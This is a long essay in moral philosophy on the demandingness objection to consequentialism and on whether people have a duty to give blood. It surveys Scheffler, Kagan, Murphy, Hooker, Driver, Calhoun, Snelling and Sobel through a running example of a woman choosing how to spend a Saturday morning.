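A formula does not explain why anyone should have such a permission. Kagan pressed this question in his 1984 paper, which reviewed Scheffler's book together with Heyd's *Supererogation* and a set of lectures by Thomas Nagel. He observed that most moral philosophers accept permissions to do less than the best without defending them, and he thought that even a common intuition was not enough to justify them. A proper defence would have to explain why Ruth may sometimes refuse to do the best act, why she must sometimes do it, and why doing it remains permissible and admirable when she could have refused. Kagan argued that most defences explain one of these at the expense of another.

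Heyd suggested that reasons to help others and reasons to pursue one's own ends cannot be compared in strength. That would leave Ruth free to choose whether to give blood, but it would also leave her free to refuse if she could save a life by lifting a finger. Heyd also thought that optional acts have a special value, which a wider duty would stifle. Titmuss believed something similar about giving blood. Kagan replied that a duty to help does not prevent anyone from helping out of concern. Ruth could be obliged to give blood and still give it because she cares about the patient.

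Nagel held that people's projects give them reasons that others do not share. Someone who badly wants to become a first-rate pianist has a strong reason to practise, but other people have very little reason to care whether she does. Kagan saw that this proves too much. If she may keep practising because her own reasons outweigh the reasons to help, then stopping to help would mean acting against the stronger reasons, and it is hard to see how that could be permissible.

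The Stanford entry gives a good answer to this. Some considerations can make an act permissible without counting towards its being required. If what the pianist would lose by helping is such a consideration, it can release her from a duty to help without giving her a duty to practise. Permissions, like duties, can have weights, and a heavier permission outweighs more duties. This shows that a moderate morality can be coherent, but not that an agent's losses really do release her from duties in this way.

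Scheffler had offered a reason for thinking so. People care about their own projects out of proportion to the value those projects have for the world at large, and he thought that having such a point of view is part of the nature of a person. Consequentialists can respond by counting each person's disappointment in the total and then requiring the best total. Scheffler thought it at least as reasonable to let people act, within limits, on this disproportionate concern. He claimed only that there is a principled reason for a moral theory to allow this, not that a theory must.

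Kagan could not find the reason. People do favour themselves, but it doesn't follow that they may. He suggested two possible arguments, one that a requirement is not genuine unless people can be moved to follow it, and the other that commitments and close relationships are valuable and need room. He was unsure whether either could be made to work. Even if they could, neither would do much to justify Ruth's choice on Saturday, since she could easily bring herself to work for an hour and no relationship depends on the newspaper.

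He also argued that Scheffler's prerogative permits far too much. Most people think they need not spend $10,000 to save a stranger's life, so M must be large enough to allow them to keep the money. But the formula compares only the size of the losses, so the same M also seems to allow a man to murder his rich uncle to gain $10,000.

Scheffler replied in 1992 that the two sums are not equal losses. A normal person who killed his uncle would also suffer horror, guilt and perhaps prison, so he loses much less by leaving the uncle alone than the other man loses by paying. This reply does not cover a psychopath, who would feel none of the horror. Scheffler therefore also proposed a "no-harm" prerogative, under which people may favour themselves only if they harm no one in the process. He argued that a ban on harming is easier to teach and obey than a duty to prevent harm, which gives the ban its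 own rationale. The change does not affect what Ruth may do, because she harms nobody whichever act she chooses.

In *The Limits of Morality* (1989) Kagan extended the attack to moderate views in general. As the Stanford entry summarises it, every moral view recognises some duty to promote the good, and nobody has managed to justify the additions that would limit it. Several philosophers have since tried to meet the challenge:

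- Fiona Woollard argues that our bodies, time and money would not really belong to us if we had to surrender them whenever others would gain slightly more. This is close to Arthur's argument about entitlements.
- Seana Shiffrin, following a suggestion of Michael Slote's, thinks it valuable to have a wide range of morally acceptable choices, which a duty always to do the best would take away.
- Frances Kamm argues that people who always had to do what was best would matter only as means to the good.

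Kagan replies that all such proposals restate the permission in grander words. That seems too quick a dismissal of Shiffrin's proposal, which has consequences that a permission based on sacrifice does not. It could allow someone to choose a career that helps others a little less than another would, even if the better career would be no greater sacrifice. Ruth needs this kind of permission if she is to give blood, but it is less clear that Shiffrin's proposal covers her case. Choosing the church hall affects a morning rather than a whole life, and the better act in the example does ten times as much good, not a little more.

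One can also question whether permissions need a deeper reason. Kagan ended his 1984 paper by warning that if nobody can defend the intuition that consequentialism demands too much, the intuition may be mistaken. Yet earlier in the paper he rejected Heyd's minimal morality on the ground that "surely" he must save a life if he can do it without any sacrifice. He offered no deeper foundation for that judgment. If it needs none, perhaps the judgment that Joe may keep his kidney needs none either. Kagan could reply that the life saved is an obvious basis for the duty to save it. The harm to Joe is real too, but the consequentialist has already counted it once, and a defender of the permission must explain why Joe may count it thirty times.

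### Fair shares

In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), the philosopher Liam Murphy dismissed the ordinary demandingness objection as little more than a defence of the way things are. His own objection to the maximising duty, which does not depend on the size of the sacrifice, was that it makes the people who comply do extra work because others don't. If every well-off person helped, Ruth would have rather little to do. Her duty is crushing only because most of them don't help.

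Murphy (1993), in *The demands of beneficence*, turned this complaint into the condition that a principle of helping should not demand more of a person as fewer others follow it. His own principle requires people to do the most good they can, but never to sacrifice more than they would have to if everyone did the same. Noggle (2009), in *Give Till It Hurts?*, quotes the thought behind it: "Surely I should only have to do my own fair share."

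Singer replied to the argument about £5 for Bengal that other people were not going to pay their part. Murphy does not dispute that, but he thinks their failure to pay gives Ruth no duty to make up the difference.

Suppose Ruth's share would be one hour of work a month, a sacrifice of 2 units, if everyone joined in. If she has not done this month's hour by Saturday, she may not read the newspaper or give blood. She must work, because Murphy's principle limits only how much she must sacrifice, and up to that limit she must still do the most good. Once she has done her hour, she may give blood, read the paper or work again. Murphy's principle is therefore stricter than Scheffler's about reading the newspaper, and it treats giving blood as a generous extra that she may add after she has met her duty elsewhere.

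Murphy uses the imaginary world in which everyone does their part only to set the size of Ruth's sacrifice. How she should spend it depends on the real world, where bed nets are still underfunded. In the imaginary world, her part could well have been to give blood, because wealthier people would have paid for the nets and her hour's wage would have done less good, but that does not settle what she should do now.

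The most common criticism of Murphy concerns rescues. Suppose two people could together save a life for $20, and one of them refuses to pay. The other's fair share is $10, which saves nobody. On Murphy's principle she has no duty to pay the full $20, and most people would find that monstrous. Chappell's *Fair Shares and Others Responsibilities* (2008) generalises the point, arguing that it may be unfair for the willing helper to suffer for other people's failings, but it is also unfair for the person in need to suffer for them, and that person stands to lose far more.

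Murphy's principle can also be too harsh. If Ruth alone could save two drowning strangers by giving up her life, no one else's inaction has increased her burden, so the principle counts her sacrifice as fair and requires her to drown. In his doctoral dissertation, *Fair Morality*, Murphy argued that his approach was preferable to Scheffler's prerogative, but the two seem to answer different complaints. One is that it may be unfair to Ruth that her neighbours stay at home, and the other is that asking for her life may be too much.

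### Rules most people could accept

Rule consequentialists use the impartial good itself to justify limits on what morality demands. In the best-known version, from Brad Hooker's *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), an act is wrong if it breaks the moral code that would have the best results if about 90 per cent of people accepted it. Accepting a code means being motivated to follow it and disapproving of those who don't, as well as obeying it.

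Hooker limits what this code demands by taking into account the effort of getting people to accept it. As Sauchelli explains, the people who must learn the code are ordinary human beings, attached to themselves and their families. Training nearly all of them to be saints, if possible at all, would take so much effort that a milder code would do more good overall. The code does require people to prevent disasters when others fail to do their part, but this duty is also limited, because Hooker counts what a person has already sacrificed over her life. Later writers on adding up sacrifices have taken this idea much further.

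This gives the best case so far for Ruth's trip to the church hall. A code that told people to earn money instead of giving blood whenever the money would do more good might look attractive while only a few follow it. If 90 per cent of people accepted it, almost nobody would give blood, and patients would die for lack of transfusions. A better code would have healthy people give blood when asked, which is a very small burden on each of them and easy to teach, and give a share of their income to people in great need. Act consequentialists look at the marginal value of Ruth's one unit, whereas Hooker asks what happens when nearly everybody has the same rule, so he counts the value of the whole blood supply.

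Ruth therefore has a duty to give blood now and then, and also to give money. The code would be unlikely to specify which to do on a given Saturday, and it would leave her some mornings to read the newspaper. But if the blood service has all the donors it needs, she may have to follow a rule that helps nobody. And if most people ignore the code, the duty to prevent disasters may require her to go back to work, since children dying of malaria is surely a disaster.

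The Stanford entry lists further difficulties. The code that is best at 80 per cent acceptance might not be best at 90 per cent. A demanding rule that most people obeyed 30 per cent of the time might do more good than an easy one they obeyed 80 per cent of the time. It is also odd for an act to be right or wrong because of what would happen if people accepted a rule that they do not accept.

Tim Mulgan later proposed a version based on the moral outlook that it would be best to teach the next generation. The calculation can then leave out the awkward problem of changing the minds of adults who already have a morality. The limit on demands works much as it does for Hooker, because children can learn only so much self-denial, and a less ambitious outlook that they absorb will do more good.

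Sauchelli (2025) argues that neither author has shown his theory to be moderate. People have learned far stranger and harder things than impartial generosity. Novice Buddhists learn that there is no lasting self, and whole societies have taught their members to accept human sacrifice or suicide attacks, apparently without great difficulty if they started young. If children could learn a demanding morality as easily, the best code might be demanding. Mulgan's theory faces extra pressure to be demanding, because he wants an outlook that we could justify to people in a future short of water and food, who would not accept our need for luxuries as a justification.

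Sauchelli's other criticism is more damaging. Suppose Mulgan's outlook allows a man to spend fifteen minutes counting the blades of grass on his lawn when he could be helping his local community. Mulgan's theory has to explain this permission by saying that teaching people otherwise would be too hard. But that seems the wrong kind of fact to make counting grass permissible, because people may find a thing hard to learn for accidental reasons that have nothing to do with whether they ought to do it. Rule consequentialism offers a reason, as Kagan had asked, but it may not be the reason why Ruth is permitted to read her newspaper.

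Sauchelli tries to repair rule consequentialism by counting only difficulties that come from evolved human nature, such as parents' attachment to their children. He admits this is not enough, since some people are violent by nature and nobody thinks a moral code should be lenient with them. In the end, he is not much troubled if rule consequentialism turns out to be demanding, at least in what it requires the present generation to give up for later ones.

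### Good enough, and merely better

Two other proposals change the maximising duty itself. A satisficing consequentialist holds that an act is right if its results are good enough, even if another act would have better results. Michael Slote defended this view in the 1980s. According to Slater's *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!* (2023), he thought it closer to common sense than maximising.

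"Good enough" can mean that people already have reasonably good lives, in which case nobody has a duty to improve them further. Children are dying of malaria, so this test does not reduce what Ruth must do. "Good enough" can also mean that the agent has achieved a reasonable share of the good open to her. If that share is two thirds, Ruth must achieve at least 33 of the 50 units, so reading the newspaper and giving blood are both wrong. Giving blood is permitted only if the threshold falls to a tenth. Staying at home is still wrong at that level, so Ruth must help but may choose the less effective way. Scheffler's prerogative gave the reverse result. Singer's moderate principle also let her choose between the blood and the wage but forbade the newspaper.

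This seems to give a defender of small local acts what they want, but it also has implications that Hurka, in *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, finds unacceptable. If a person is in intense pain and you could relieve all of it without any sacrifice, this kind of satisficing lets you relieve only part of it. If many people are in pain, it lets you help only some of them. Ruth's choice between blood and wages has a similar structure, since she could do ten times as much good for the same sacrifice. So does a case from Kagan's 1989 book, in which someone goes into a burning building and brings out a bird instead of a child. Later writers on the conditional duty to help most have made that case famous.

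A satisficing duty also takes no account of how much the helper must sacrifice. If people must do at least half the good they could, and Ruth could save six people by dying, she may have to die to save three. Chappell (2019), in *Willpower Satisficing*, therefore based the threshold on effort instead of results. People must do the most good they can without excessive effort, and if they choose to go further, they may not pass over a better act that is no harder. Ruth must therefore do an hour's work unless it would take excessive effort, perhaps because she is exhausted, in which case she may stay at home. Either way, she may not give blood instead, because working is just as easy for her and does more good.

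Weber (2025), in *When Enough Is Not Enough*, reports a case from Joe Slater that makes this verdict look harsh. A woman gives all her savings, far more than duty requires, to research on a disease that her mother spent her career trying to cure. Another charity would do slightly more good with the money. Few people would condemn her, but if the two gifts count as equally hard, Chappell's rule makes hers wrong. If her preference makes the better gift slightly harder, she does nothing wrong. But by the same reasoning, someone who has braved a fire would be allowed to leave one of three people behind because he slightly disliked that person.

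Weber's remedy is to compare the extra good with the extra burden, which he recognises has the same structure as Scheffler's formula. The woman with the savings may follow her preference because the difference in good is small. The man in the fire may not, because a life is far too much to lose for a slight dislike. Ruth's reason for preferring the church hall would have to be strong enough to justify losing 45 units of good. Weber also uses the ratio to rule out trivial duties. A man with a spare bunch of flowers need not leave his comfortable chair in bad weather to take them to his elderly neighbour, who would enjoy them only a little. This kindness is beyond duty because it does so little good, whereas giving a unit of blood that saved a life at little burden to the donor would not be.

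Scalar consequentialists drop the idea of duty. Alastair Norcross, the best-known of them, holds that acts are only better or worse, and that none is simply right or wrong. For Ruth, working is best, giving blood is next and staying at home is worst, but she has no duty to choose any of them. Most charity analysts could accept this view, since it turns their rankings into a moral theory without adding a premise about duty.

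Case argues that neither satisficing nor scalar consequentialism is less demanding than the maximising kind. He thinks people find Singer's conclusion disturbing mainly because it implies that they have most reason, all things considered, to give nearly everything away, not because it says they are required to. An old law that nobody enforces may impose heavy requirements, but it would be strange to worry about them. Norcross says that calling murder very bad gives us as much reason to avoid it as calling it wrong would. If so, Case argues, calling it very bad to keep one's spare income must also give us as much reason to give it away as calling it wrong would.

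A defender of the scalar view can reply that wrong acts deserve blame and guilt, while acts that are merely less than the best do not. Weber treats the demandingness objection as being about blame in this way. Case answers that consequentialists need not accept that wrong acts deserve blame. J. J. C. Smart, for one, thought the only sensible question about blame was whom it would be useful to blame. Case adds that if blame is a burden, the prospect of it is a further reason to make the sacrifice, so two theories that differ over blame also differ over the reasons for acting.

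Case's argument seems right about anyone who wants to know what to do. If Ruth asks a scalar consequentialist for advice on Saturday morning, he will tell her to go to work, for the same reasons a maximiser would give. The argument is less convincing as an account of what people object to. Many would accept that Ruth would do better to work, and object only to telling her afterwards that she had done wrong by giving blood.

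## Everyday help as a duty, 1992 to 2026

If only results count, Ruth has a duty to give blood only when nothing else she could do that morning would do more good. But people condemn some failures to help without comparing results. *Addressing Incidental Findings in Neuroimaging Studies* (Nix, 2026) quotes three examples that Jeremy Bentham gave in 1789. A woman's headdress catches fire, and a man with water at hand just laughs. A drunk man falls face down in a puddle, and someone who could save him by moving his head leaves him there. A man is about to carry a lighted candle into a room strewn with gunpowder, and another man who knows about the powder doesn't warn him.

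Bentham asked why the law should not require people to save others from harm when they can do so safely. As a utilitarian, he could explain each case by weighing a life against a moment's effort. Most people would not need that calculation to condemn the man who laughed at the burning woman instead of helping her. They would condemn him even if a neighbour had put the fire out a second later, because he plainly did not care whether she burned. So a failure to help may be bad because of the indifference behind it, even when it does not affect the outcome. Ruth may then have a reason to give blood at the church hall that does not depend on how much good her blood would do compared with her wage.

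### Bad but not wrong

Spending an hour giving blood resembles a case that the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson described in *A Defense of Abortion* (1971). You wake to find that strangers have connected a famous violinist to your kidneys, and he will die if you unplug him. Thomson thought you may unplug him if he needs you for nine months. If he needs only an hour, and your health won't suffer, she thought it would be indecent to refuse, although he still has no right to your kidneys. She did not think everyone is morally required to do as much as the Good Samaritan of the Bible, who went well out of his way to help a wounded stranger, but she thought people should be at least Minimally Decent Samaritans.

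Thomson's readers disagree about how serious a charge indecency is. An Oxford University Press summary of her essay presents minimal decency as a moral requirement, which would make an indecent refusal wrong. Atkins and Nance (2015), in *Defending the Suberogatory*, compare her "indecent" acts with acts that are bad but not wrong.

Julia Driver, another American philosopher, made that category well known in "The Suberogatory" (1992). Suberogatory acts, the mirror image of supererogatory ones, are in her words "bad to do, but not forbidden". Suppose you board a train and want the window seat, but taking it will stop a couple from sitting together. You are within your rights to take it, and leaving it would be kind, but Driver thought that taking it is worse than neutral. She said something similar about a friend who once helped you move house and now needs help with her own move. You never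 promised to return the favour, so it seems too strong to say that you must, but refusing would be bad if you have nothing else to do.

Hallie Rose Liberto replied in *Denying the Suberogatory* (2012) that Driver's cases are either neutral or wrong once someone fills in the details. If the couple say that this is their last journey before one of them goes to war, it is wrong to take the seat. Liberto thought Driver missed this by assuming that every wrong act violates somebody's rights. A man who lets a toddler drown to save an expensive suit may violate no right, but he does wrong, and Liberto called such acts "mere wrongs". Other people have a moral reason to prevent violations of rights, but she thought they have a reason not to interfere with mere wrongs.

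Atkins and Nance object that ethicists use "impermissible" to mean forbidden, and that it is odd to forbid something that nobody has any reason to prevent. They add that allowing "mere duties", which nobody has any reason to enforce, would abolish the supererogatory, since one could then say that Urmson's soldier had a mere duty to leap on the grenade.

The objection about forbidden acts seems weak. Judge Flaherty refused to make David Shimp give bone marrow to his cousin but still called Shimp's refusal indefensible, and few people find that odd. The parallel with the soldier is also weak, because the loss of his life explains why he had no duty. A passenger loses very little by giving up a window seat, so a defender of Driver needs another explanation of why keeping it isn't wrong. One possibility is Arthur's idea of entitlement, since the passenger got there first. Another is to look at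 character instead of single acts. Christian Culak's "The Suberogatory as Bad Character" (2025), as summarised on PhilPeople, describes people disposed to get away with bad acts that are only just permissible. We could learn little about Ruth's character from one Saturday with the newspaper, but a good deal from thirty years of them.

If Driver is right, Ruth does nothing wrong by reading the paper or by giving blood, but her neighbours may think a little worse of her for reading the paper. This view is much closer to ordinary opinion than Scheffler's prerogative, under which she was allowed to stay at home but not to go to the church hall.

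### Help that people expect but cannot claim

The philosopher Cheshire Calhoun took up the same middle ground in her essay "Common Decency" (2004) and in an earlier lecture, *Expecting Common Decency* (2002). The lecture begins with Dickens's Scrooge, who owes his clerk no more than the agreed wage and owes nothing to carol singers or his nephew. He clearly wrongs none of these people, yet he is contemptible. Calhoun argues that this is because he withholds "moral gifts", the small favours and mercies that people count on from anyone even minimally decent.

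Nobody can demand a moral gift as a right, but others may criticise someone who withholds it and say that he ought to have given it. Giving it earns no special credit, and a brief thank-you is enough. Calhoun's practical test is whether you could ask for the favour without owing a debt of gratitude. Asking a stranger the time passes this test, but asking him to tow your car out of a snowdrift does not.

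A small gift becomes a matter of common decency when it takes little effort and is obviously good. Convention largely determines which small gifts people expect. Tying a shoelace for a stranger whose arms are full is no harder than opening a door for him, but people expect only the door, because a stranger who kneels at your feet might want something. Convention also makes the effort feel smaller, as when bus passengers board already expecting to give up their seats to the elderly. Because such gifts are reliable, people can go out without a map or a watch and ask strangers for directions or the time.

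Standards of decency therefore vary from place to place. During the Second World War, the villagers of Le Chambon in France came to see hiding Jewish refugees from the Nazis as only to be expected, despite the grave risk to themselves.

Of the modest acts in this debate, giving to the local collection tin fits Calhoun's account best. Scrooge's refusal to give at Christmas is one of her examples. Giving blood fits less well, at least in Britain. It takes little effort, but only a small minority of adults do it and the blood service thanks them as benefactors, so by Calhoun's test it goes beyond common decency. Monthly gifts to a malaria charity probably go further beyond it still, so villagers may think Ruth mean for walking past the tin and have no opinion about the bed nets.

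Calhoun's theory can't defend small local acts against a maximising moral theory, though it seems to. She assumes that some moral theory has already separated what people must do from what is good but optional, and that conventions then pick common decencies from the optional acts. Act consequentialism leaves conventions almost no optional acts to pick from.

### One rescuer and many

The duty of easy rescue does not depend on convention. Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Sahakian (2016), in *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society*, state it formally, in a paper arguing that researchers may use patients' records without consent when the risk is minimal. Slightly reworded, it says:

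- **Easy rescue:** if some action costs X little and benefits Y greatly, X ought to do it.
- **Collective easy rescue:** if Y benefits greatly when X₁ to Xₙ all do something, and it costs each of them little, each of them ought to do it.

They illustrate the collective duty with blood. Suppose everyone could receive a vial by post, and a few millilitres from each person would end the shortage. Then everyone ought to fill a vial, even though no single vial would save anybody.

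Real donors give a whole unit, but they are in much the same position. Patients would die if donors as a group stopped coming, but another donor can usually replace Ruth, so it is hard to say that her hour saved any particular patient. An individual duty to donate seems to depend on her having done so.

The collective duty raises the problem of how a group's duty becomes a duty for each member. Giubilini, Douglas and Savulescu (2018) address this for vaccines in *The moral obligation to be vaccinated*. Diseases such as measles stop spreading once roughly 90 to 95 per cent of people are immune, and one more vaccination hardly changes the share who are immune. The three argue that the community has a duty of easy rescue to reach the threshold, and that fairness requires it to spread the burden evenly. On their view, each person therefore ought to be vaccinated, unless it would be unusually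 burdensome for her.

Giubilini and colleagues also borrow an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Many wounded men lie thirsty in a desert, and an equal number of helpers have a pint of water each. If the helpers pour their pints into a cart for everyone to share, each pint gives each man perhaps one extra drop. If each pint went to one man instead, a helper who kept hers would clearly leave one man without water. They find it plausible that the method of delivery makes no moral difference. A blood bank combines both methods, since donors fill a common stock and patients receive whole units from it. Ruth's contribution is therefore easier to see than a pint poured into the cart, although she will never know which patient received it.

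### Snelling's case for a duty to give blood

Paul Snelling, a British lecturer in nursing, makes the fullest argument for a duty to give blood in *Challenging the moral status of blood donation* (2014). He starts with how blood services address the public. The British service's slogan was "Do something amazing". In one of its films, a mother who had needed transfusions calls donors "really special people", and the chief executive thanks a man who had given nearly 140 times. Snelling infers that the service regards giving blood as supererogatory. The World Health Organization says that donors act from both altruism and a sense of moral duty, a position he considers muddled.

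Snelling then argues from beneficence, applying Singer's argument to a lack of donated blood instead of a lack of food. He concludes that it is wrong not to give, because donors can prevent suffering and death without sacrificing anything nearly as important. He thinks donors lose so little, compared with what patients gain, that the usual objection that a moral theory demands too much does not arise.

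Snelling's second argument is about free riding, which means benefiting from a shared scheme without contributing to it. Almost everyone would accept a transfusion if they needed one, so he thinks fairness requires them to help keep up the blood supply. An earlier British advertisement for organ donation similarly pointed out that nearly everyone would take an organ but most people put off registering as donors.

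The best-known critic of such arguments is the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, who denied that people can give you a benefit you never asked for and then demand something in return. Snelling replies that patients do ask for blood when they consent to a transfusion. Nozick also held that people don't have to contribute to a scheme if doing so burdens them more than the scheme benefits them. Snelling counts among the benefits the assurance that blood will be available, which even people who never need it enjoy.

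Snelling limits the duty in several ways. It applies only to people who are able to give, which excludes anyone who has had a transfusion or a recent tattoo. The argument from free riding covers only those who would accept blood themselves. The duty is also prima facie, so a stronger duty can override it. If Snelling has promised to drive his neighbour to see a sick relative, he may miss the donation session. He also does not have to travel to Gloucester when the mobile unit will visit his own small town next month. The duty is to be a blood donor in general, and by that standard he calls his own nine donations in thirty years a meagre return.

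Snelling doesn't see a sharp boundary between duty and generosity. He ranks kinds of donation by the burden on the donor, from samples for research to a living person's kidney, and thinks the duty to donate weakens as the burden grows. British practice seemed to treat blood as the first donation on this scale that goes beyond duty. He would include at least blood donation in the duty, and probably some considerably more burdensome donations too.

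He thinks the language of gifts is misleading because it implies that people who never give have done nothing wrong. It also sets donors apart as unusually kind, which may put other people off, though most donors in a Spanish study did not see themselves that way. He prefers an Indian advertisement in which a girl with thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder, thanks a man in a coffee shop for his blood. When the man admits that he has never given any, she wrinkles her nose, says "Never mind. Next time?" and moves on to another table.

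Snelling concedes that telling people they have a duty might reduce donations. If so, a consequentialist would have to believe that giving blood is obligatory but keep advertising it as a gift.

A larger weakness of his argument from beneficence is that it compares giving blood only with not giving it. If Ruth could work the extra shift instead, the same reasoning implies that she should, as Singer's strong principle did. The argument from free riding avoids this problem because it concerns what Ruth owes to a scheme she would use herself.

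### The faint, the generous and the well supplied

Fainting once while giving blood is unpleasant but probably still a small burden to bear for a patient's life. If a donor faints every time, or dreads the needle for days beforehand, the burden is no longer small, and Giubilini and colleagues would excuse him, as they excuse people who are allergic to a vaccine. They think someone who refuses a vaccine because it would distress him may still owe a different contribution of similar worth, as pacifists do when they are excused from military service. A donor who often faints could perhaps drive other donors to the session instead.

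Rules can also make it riskier to help. *And If It Takes Lying* discusses people whose blood is safe but whom the rules turn away. Kyle Freeman gave blood nineteen times in Canada between 1990 and 2002 by concealing that he had sex with men, and a court later ordered him to pay C$10,000. The paper concludes that, even if giving blood is normally a duty, giving it at such a risk generally goes beyond duty. That is surely right about the financial risk, but the paper is too lenient about the lying, since Freeman's last donation tested positive for syphilis.

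Suppose a woman already gives a third of her income to malaria charities. Snelling's argument from beneficence makes no allowance for what she has given, and an hour spent giving blood is still a small thing to ask. The argument from free riding applies to her too, because her gifts add nothing to the blood bank she would draw from. *And If It Takes Lying* adds that a hospital cannot transfuse money. These arguments produce a duty close to home that great generosity elsewhere does not cancel, which few arguments in the demandingness debate do. The duty is light, though, and it's not obvious that anyone should blame her for neglecting it.

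Finally, suppose Ruth's country has all the blood it needs. Snelling assumed that Britain roughly did, since news reports seldom described treatment cut short for lack of blood. Under the argument from beneficence, she would then have hardly any duty to give, and the same is true under Singer's principles. Giubilini and colleagues say that people who can be vaccinated must be, even when enough others already are. They compare someone who refuses to a tax evader, whom the public condemns even if the lost money makes no difference to the treasury. But a treasury can always use more money, whereas red cells go out of date within weeks and collecting an unneeded unit only wastes the nurses' time. Snelling says that people ought to give blood "or to offer to give it". In a well-supplied country, Ruth could do her fair share by registering and coming when the service writes to her.

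### Kant on indifference

A Kantian can explain why Ruth should offer without supposing that she must do the most good. Kant described a prosperous man who sees others struggling and thinks it no concern of his. Kant argued that the man could not will that everyone be this indifferent, because he would sometimes need help himself. So he must care about other people's happiness, which is the basis of the imperfect duty to help. In *Moral Improvisation*, Herman (2007) explains that Kant named two ends everyone must adopt, one's own perfection and the happiness of others. She thinks readers rarely take them seriously enough.

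Ruth violates this duty if she doesn't care whether patients get blood, even if she never misses a session at which someone needs her. If she does care, she may give blood even when the wage would do more good, because Kant did not tell people to maximise total happiness. A maximiser will reply that anyone who really cares about other people's happiness would want to produce ten times as much of it. A Kantian can answer that caring about people means caring about each of them, so a patient's recovery isn't merely a smaller quantity of what the children would gain.

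This latitude may still be too wide, since everyone can always plan to help later. Björnsson's *Responsibility*, a reply to some later lectures of Calhoun's, suggests how to narrow it. He thinks people resent, at least mildly, someone who never contributes despite plenty of easy chances. If a stranger asks you the way, you are not to blame for walking on because you are deep in thought, but you are if you walk on because the request means nothing to you. Björnsson also thinks people have some authority over how much their own projects matter. Within limits, an activity you regard as quite important is quite important, and it can outweigh fairly strong reasons to help. But you must give other people a certain weight over time, so you cannot rely on these excuses indefinitely.

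On Björnsson's view, Ruth should take the blood service's letter seriously and needs a reason to decline it, though the reason may be quite ordinary. If a malaria charity also writes to her, the view seems to leave it largely to her which request to answer.

### How certain must the benefit be?

Koplin and colleagues used the duty of easy rescue to argue that scientists who scan healthy volunteers' brains should look for signs of serious disease. Nix, a Canadian doctor, argues that the duty is a poor guide in this case because it applies only when helping is virtually certain to benefit the person in danger and to burden both people very little. In one study of 1,000 scans, 21 showed a potentially serious abnormality. Radiologists found all 21 but raised 158 false alarms, each of which could bring a healthy person weeks of anxiety and further tests. Even a correct finding may not help. Of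 98 patients with one kind of harmless-looking cyst, 93 had needed no surgery ten years later.

If Nix's conditions are right, the individual duty of easy rescue doesn't cover giving blood, because Ruth can't be virtually certain that her unit will help anyone. It wouldn't cover donating a bed net either, since most children who sleep under one would have survived without it.

The conditions look too strict even for Bentham's examples. A man with a candle might well have crossed the room without setting off the gunpowder, so the warning might not have prevented any harm. Porsdam Mann and colleagues hold, more plausibly, that the duty requires less of the helper when the benefit is less likely. Ruth's unit of blood takes an hour to give and has a fair chance of helping a very sick person, so the duty could still hold despite a good deal of uncertainty. Nix's argument is much stronger where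 the attempt to help may harm the person it is meant for, as his scans show. Blood services reduce that danger by screening donors and testing their blood.

Giubilini and Savulescu (2019), in *Demandingness and Public Health Ethics*, admit that people mostly have to rely on intuition to tell which sacrifices are small enough to be required, and that intuitions are not always clear. They think someone might have a duty to give blood if that were the only way to save a life, but note that many people would deny any duty to give a stranger a kidney.

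### Paying for a duty

Giubilini and Savulescu also propose that the state may compel people to do what is already their easy moral duty, but should offer incentives or compensation when the public good requires more than duty does. They do not apply this rule to blood donors. If it did apply, Snelling's conclusion would weaken the case for paying donors and, awkwardly, give some support to compelling them. Giubilini and colleagues offer a partial answer, much like Judge Flaherty's. They think a person can have a moral duty to accept a needle that others ought not to force on her.

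Titmuss thought that payment would spoil a gift. Payment seems to do less damage to a duty, since jurors often receive an allowance and jury service is still a duty. *Paying Blood Donors in the 21st Century*, published in January 2026 by AABB, an international association for transfusion medicine, suggests something similar. It recommends that blood services present reimbursement as recognition of a donor's time, not as payment for blood. It also describes systems in Latin America where patients' relatives have to find replacement donors, which makes giving an obligation for families instead of the public.

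In the United States, most whole-blood donors are unpaid, but most plasma, the liquid part of blood, comes from paid donors. American plasma supplies much of the world's plasma medicine. Canada and much of Europe prefer unpaid donors on principle but still rely on this plasma. The AABB article asks whether countries that reject payment are comfortable depending on countries that allow it.

Payment also undercuts the argument from free riding. A patient whose health service bought medicine made from paid plasma need not give plasma to be fair to the donors, because they have been paid, although he may still worry that many of them sold it because they were poor. Someone who receives a stranger's unpaid red cells cannot give that reason for not donating. Snelling's argument is therefore strongest in the system that Titmuss admired, where donors are unpaid and people describe donation as a gift.

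## Whose costs count and how they add up, 2004 to 2026

Snelling thought the usual complaint about demanding theories did not apply to giving blood, because donors lose so little. Like nearly everyone in this debate, he measured the demand by what the helper loses. In 2007 the American philosopher David Sobel asked why the loss to a person who goes without help should not also count as a demand.

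### Joe's kidney and Sally's life

In Sobel's *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection*, Joe has two healthy kidneys and could live a decent but reduced life with one, and Sally will die unless she gets one of his. Consequentialism requires Joe to give it to her, and the demandingness objection is that this is too much to require of him. But Sally could complain that a theory that lets Joe refuse is too demanding on her, since she would lose her life under that theory, while Joe would lose only a kidney under consequentialism.

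Most philosophers would say that Sally has misunderstood the objection, and Sobel asked what her mistake was. The only answer he could find was that costs a theory requires people to bear matter more than costs it allows them to suffer when others don't help. That may be true, but consequentialists deny it, since they hold people just as responsible for harm they allow as for harm they cause. So the objection works only for someone who has already rejected consequentialism for another reason. Sobel concluded that the size of Joe's sacrifice cannot be the basic reason why he may keep his kidney, but he did not conclude that Joe must give it up.

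The same is true of gifts of money. *Is Consequentialism More Demanding?* (2016), a short blog post that takes up Sobel's argument, argues that moderate views of helping are far worse for the poorest people than consequentialism is for the rich.

Ordinary morality can also require enormous sacrifices. Sally may not steal Joe's kidney, even if she will die without it. MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell (2023), in *The Demandingness Objection*, use this to argue that rival theories are sometimes more demanding than utilitarianism. They add that many philosophers who resist its demands in peacetime accept that people may have to give up their property or their lives in a war. Tanyi, in *Moral Demands and Ethical Theory*, mentions a strict Kantian ban on lying, which would forbid lying even to save a life. He asks why critics then single out consequentialism. If they answer that it ignores people's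 integrity, or the difference between doing and allowing harm, then they are objecting to that rather than to how much consequentialism demands.

Sobel tried several ways of rescuing the objection, one of which was to consider a whole life instead of a single kidney. Ordinary morality seldom requires a large sacrifice, while consequentialism would require one after another. He agreed that, as the world is, complying with consequentialism over a lifetime costs much more than complying with its rivals. But if everyone complied, the average person would do at least as well as under any other theory, because consequentialism maximises the total. It looks worse only if we count the costs of complying and ignore the costs of going without help.

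Another version of the objection is that consequentialism never gives people a break from its demands. Sobel imagined a "Morality Reduced Weekend" that would provide one, but replied that people who go without help don't get weekends off either.

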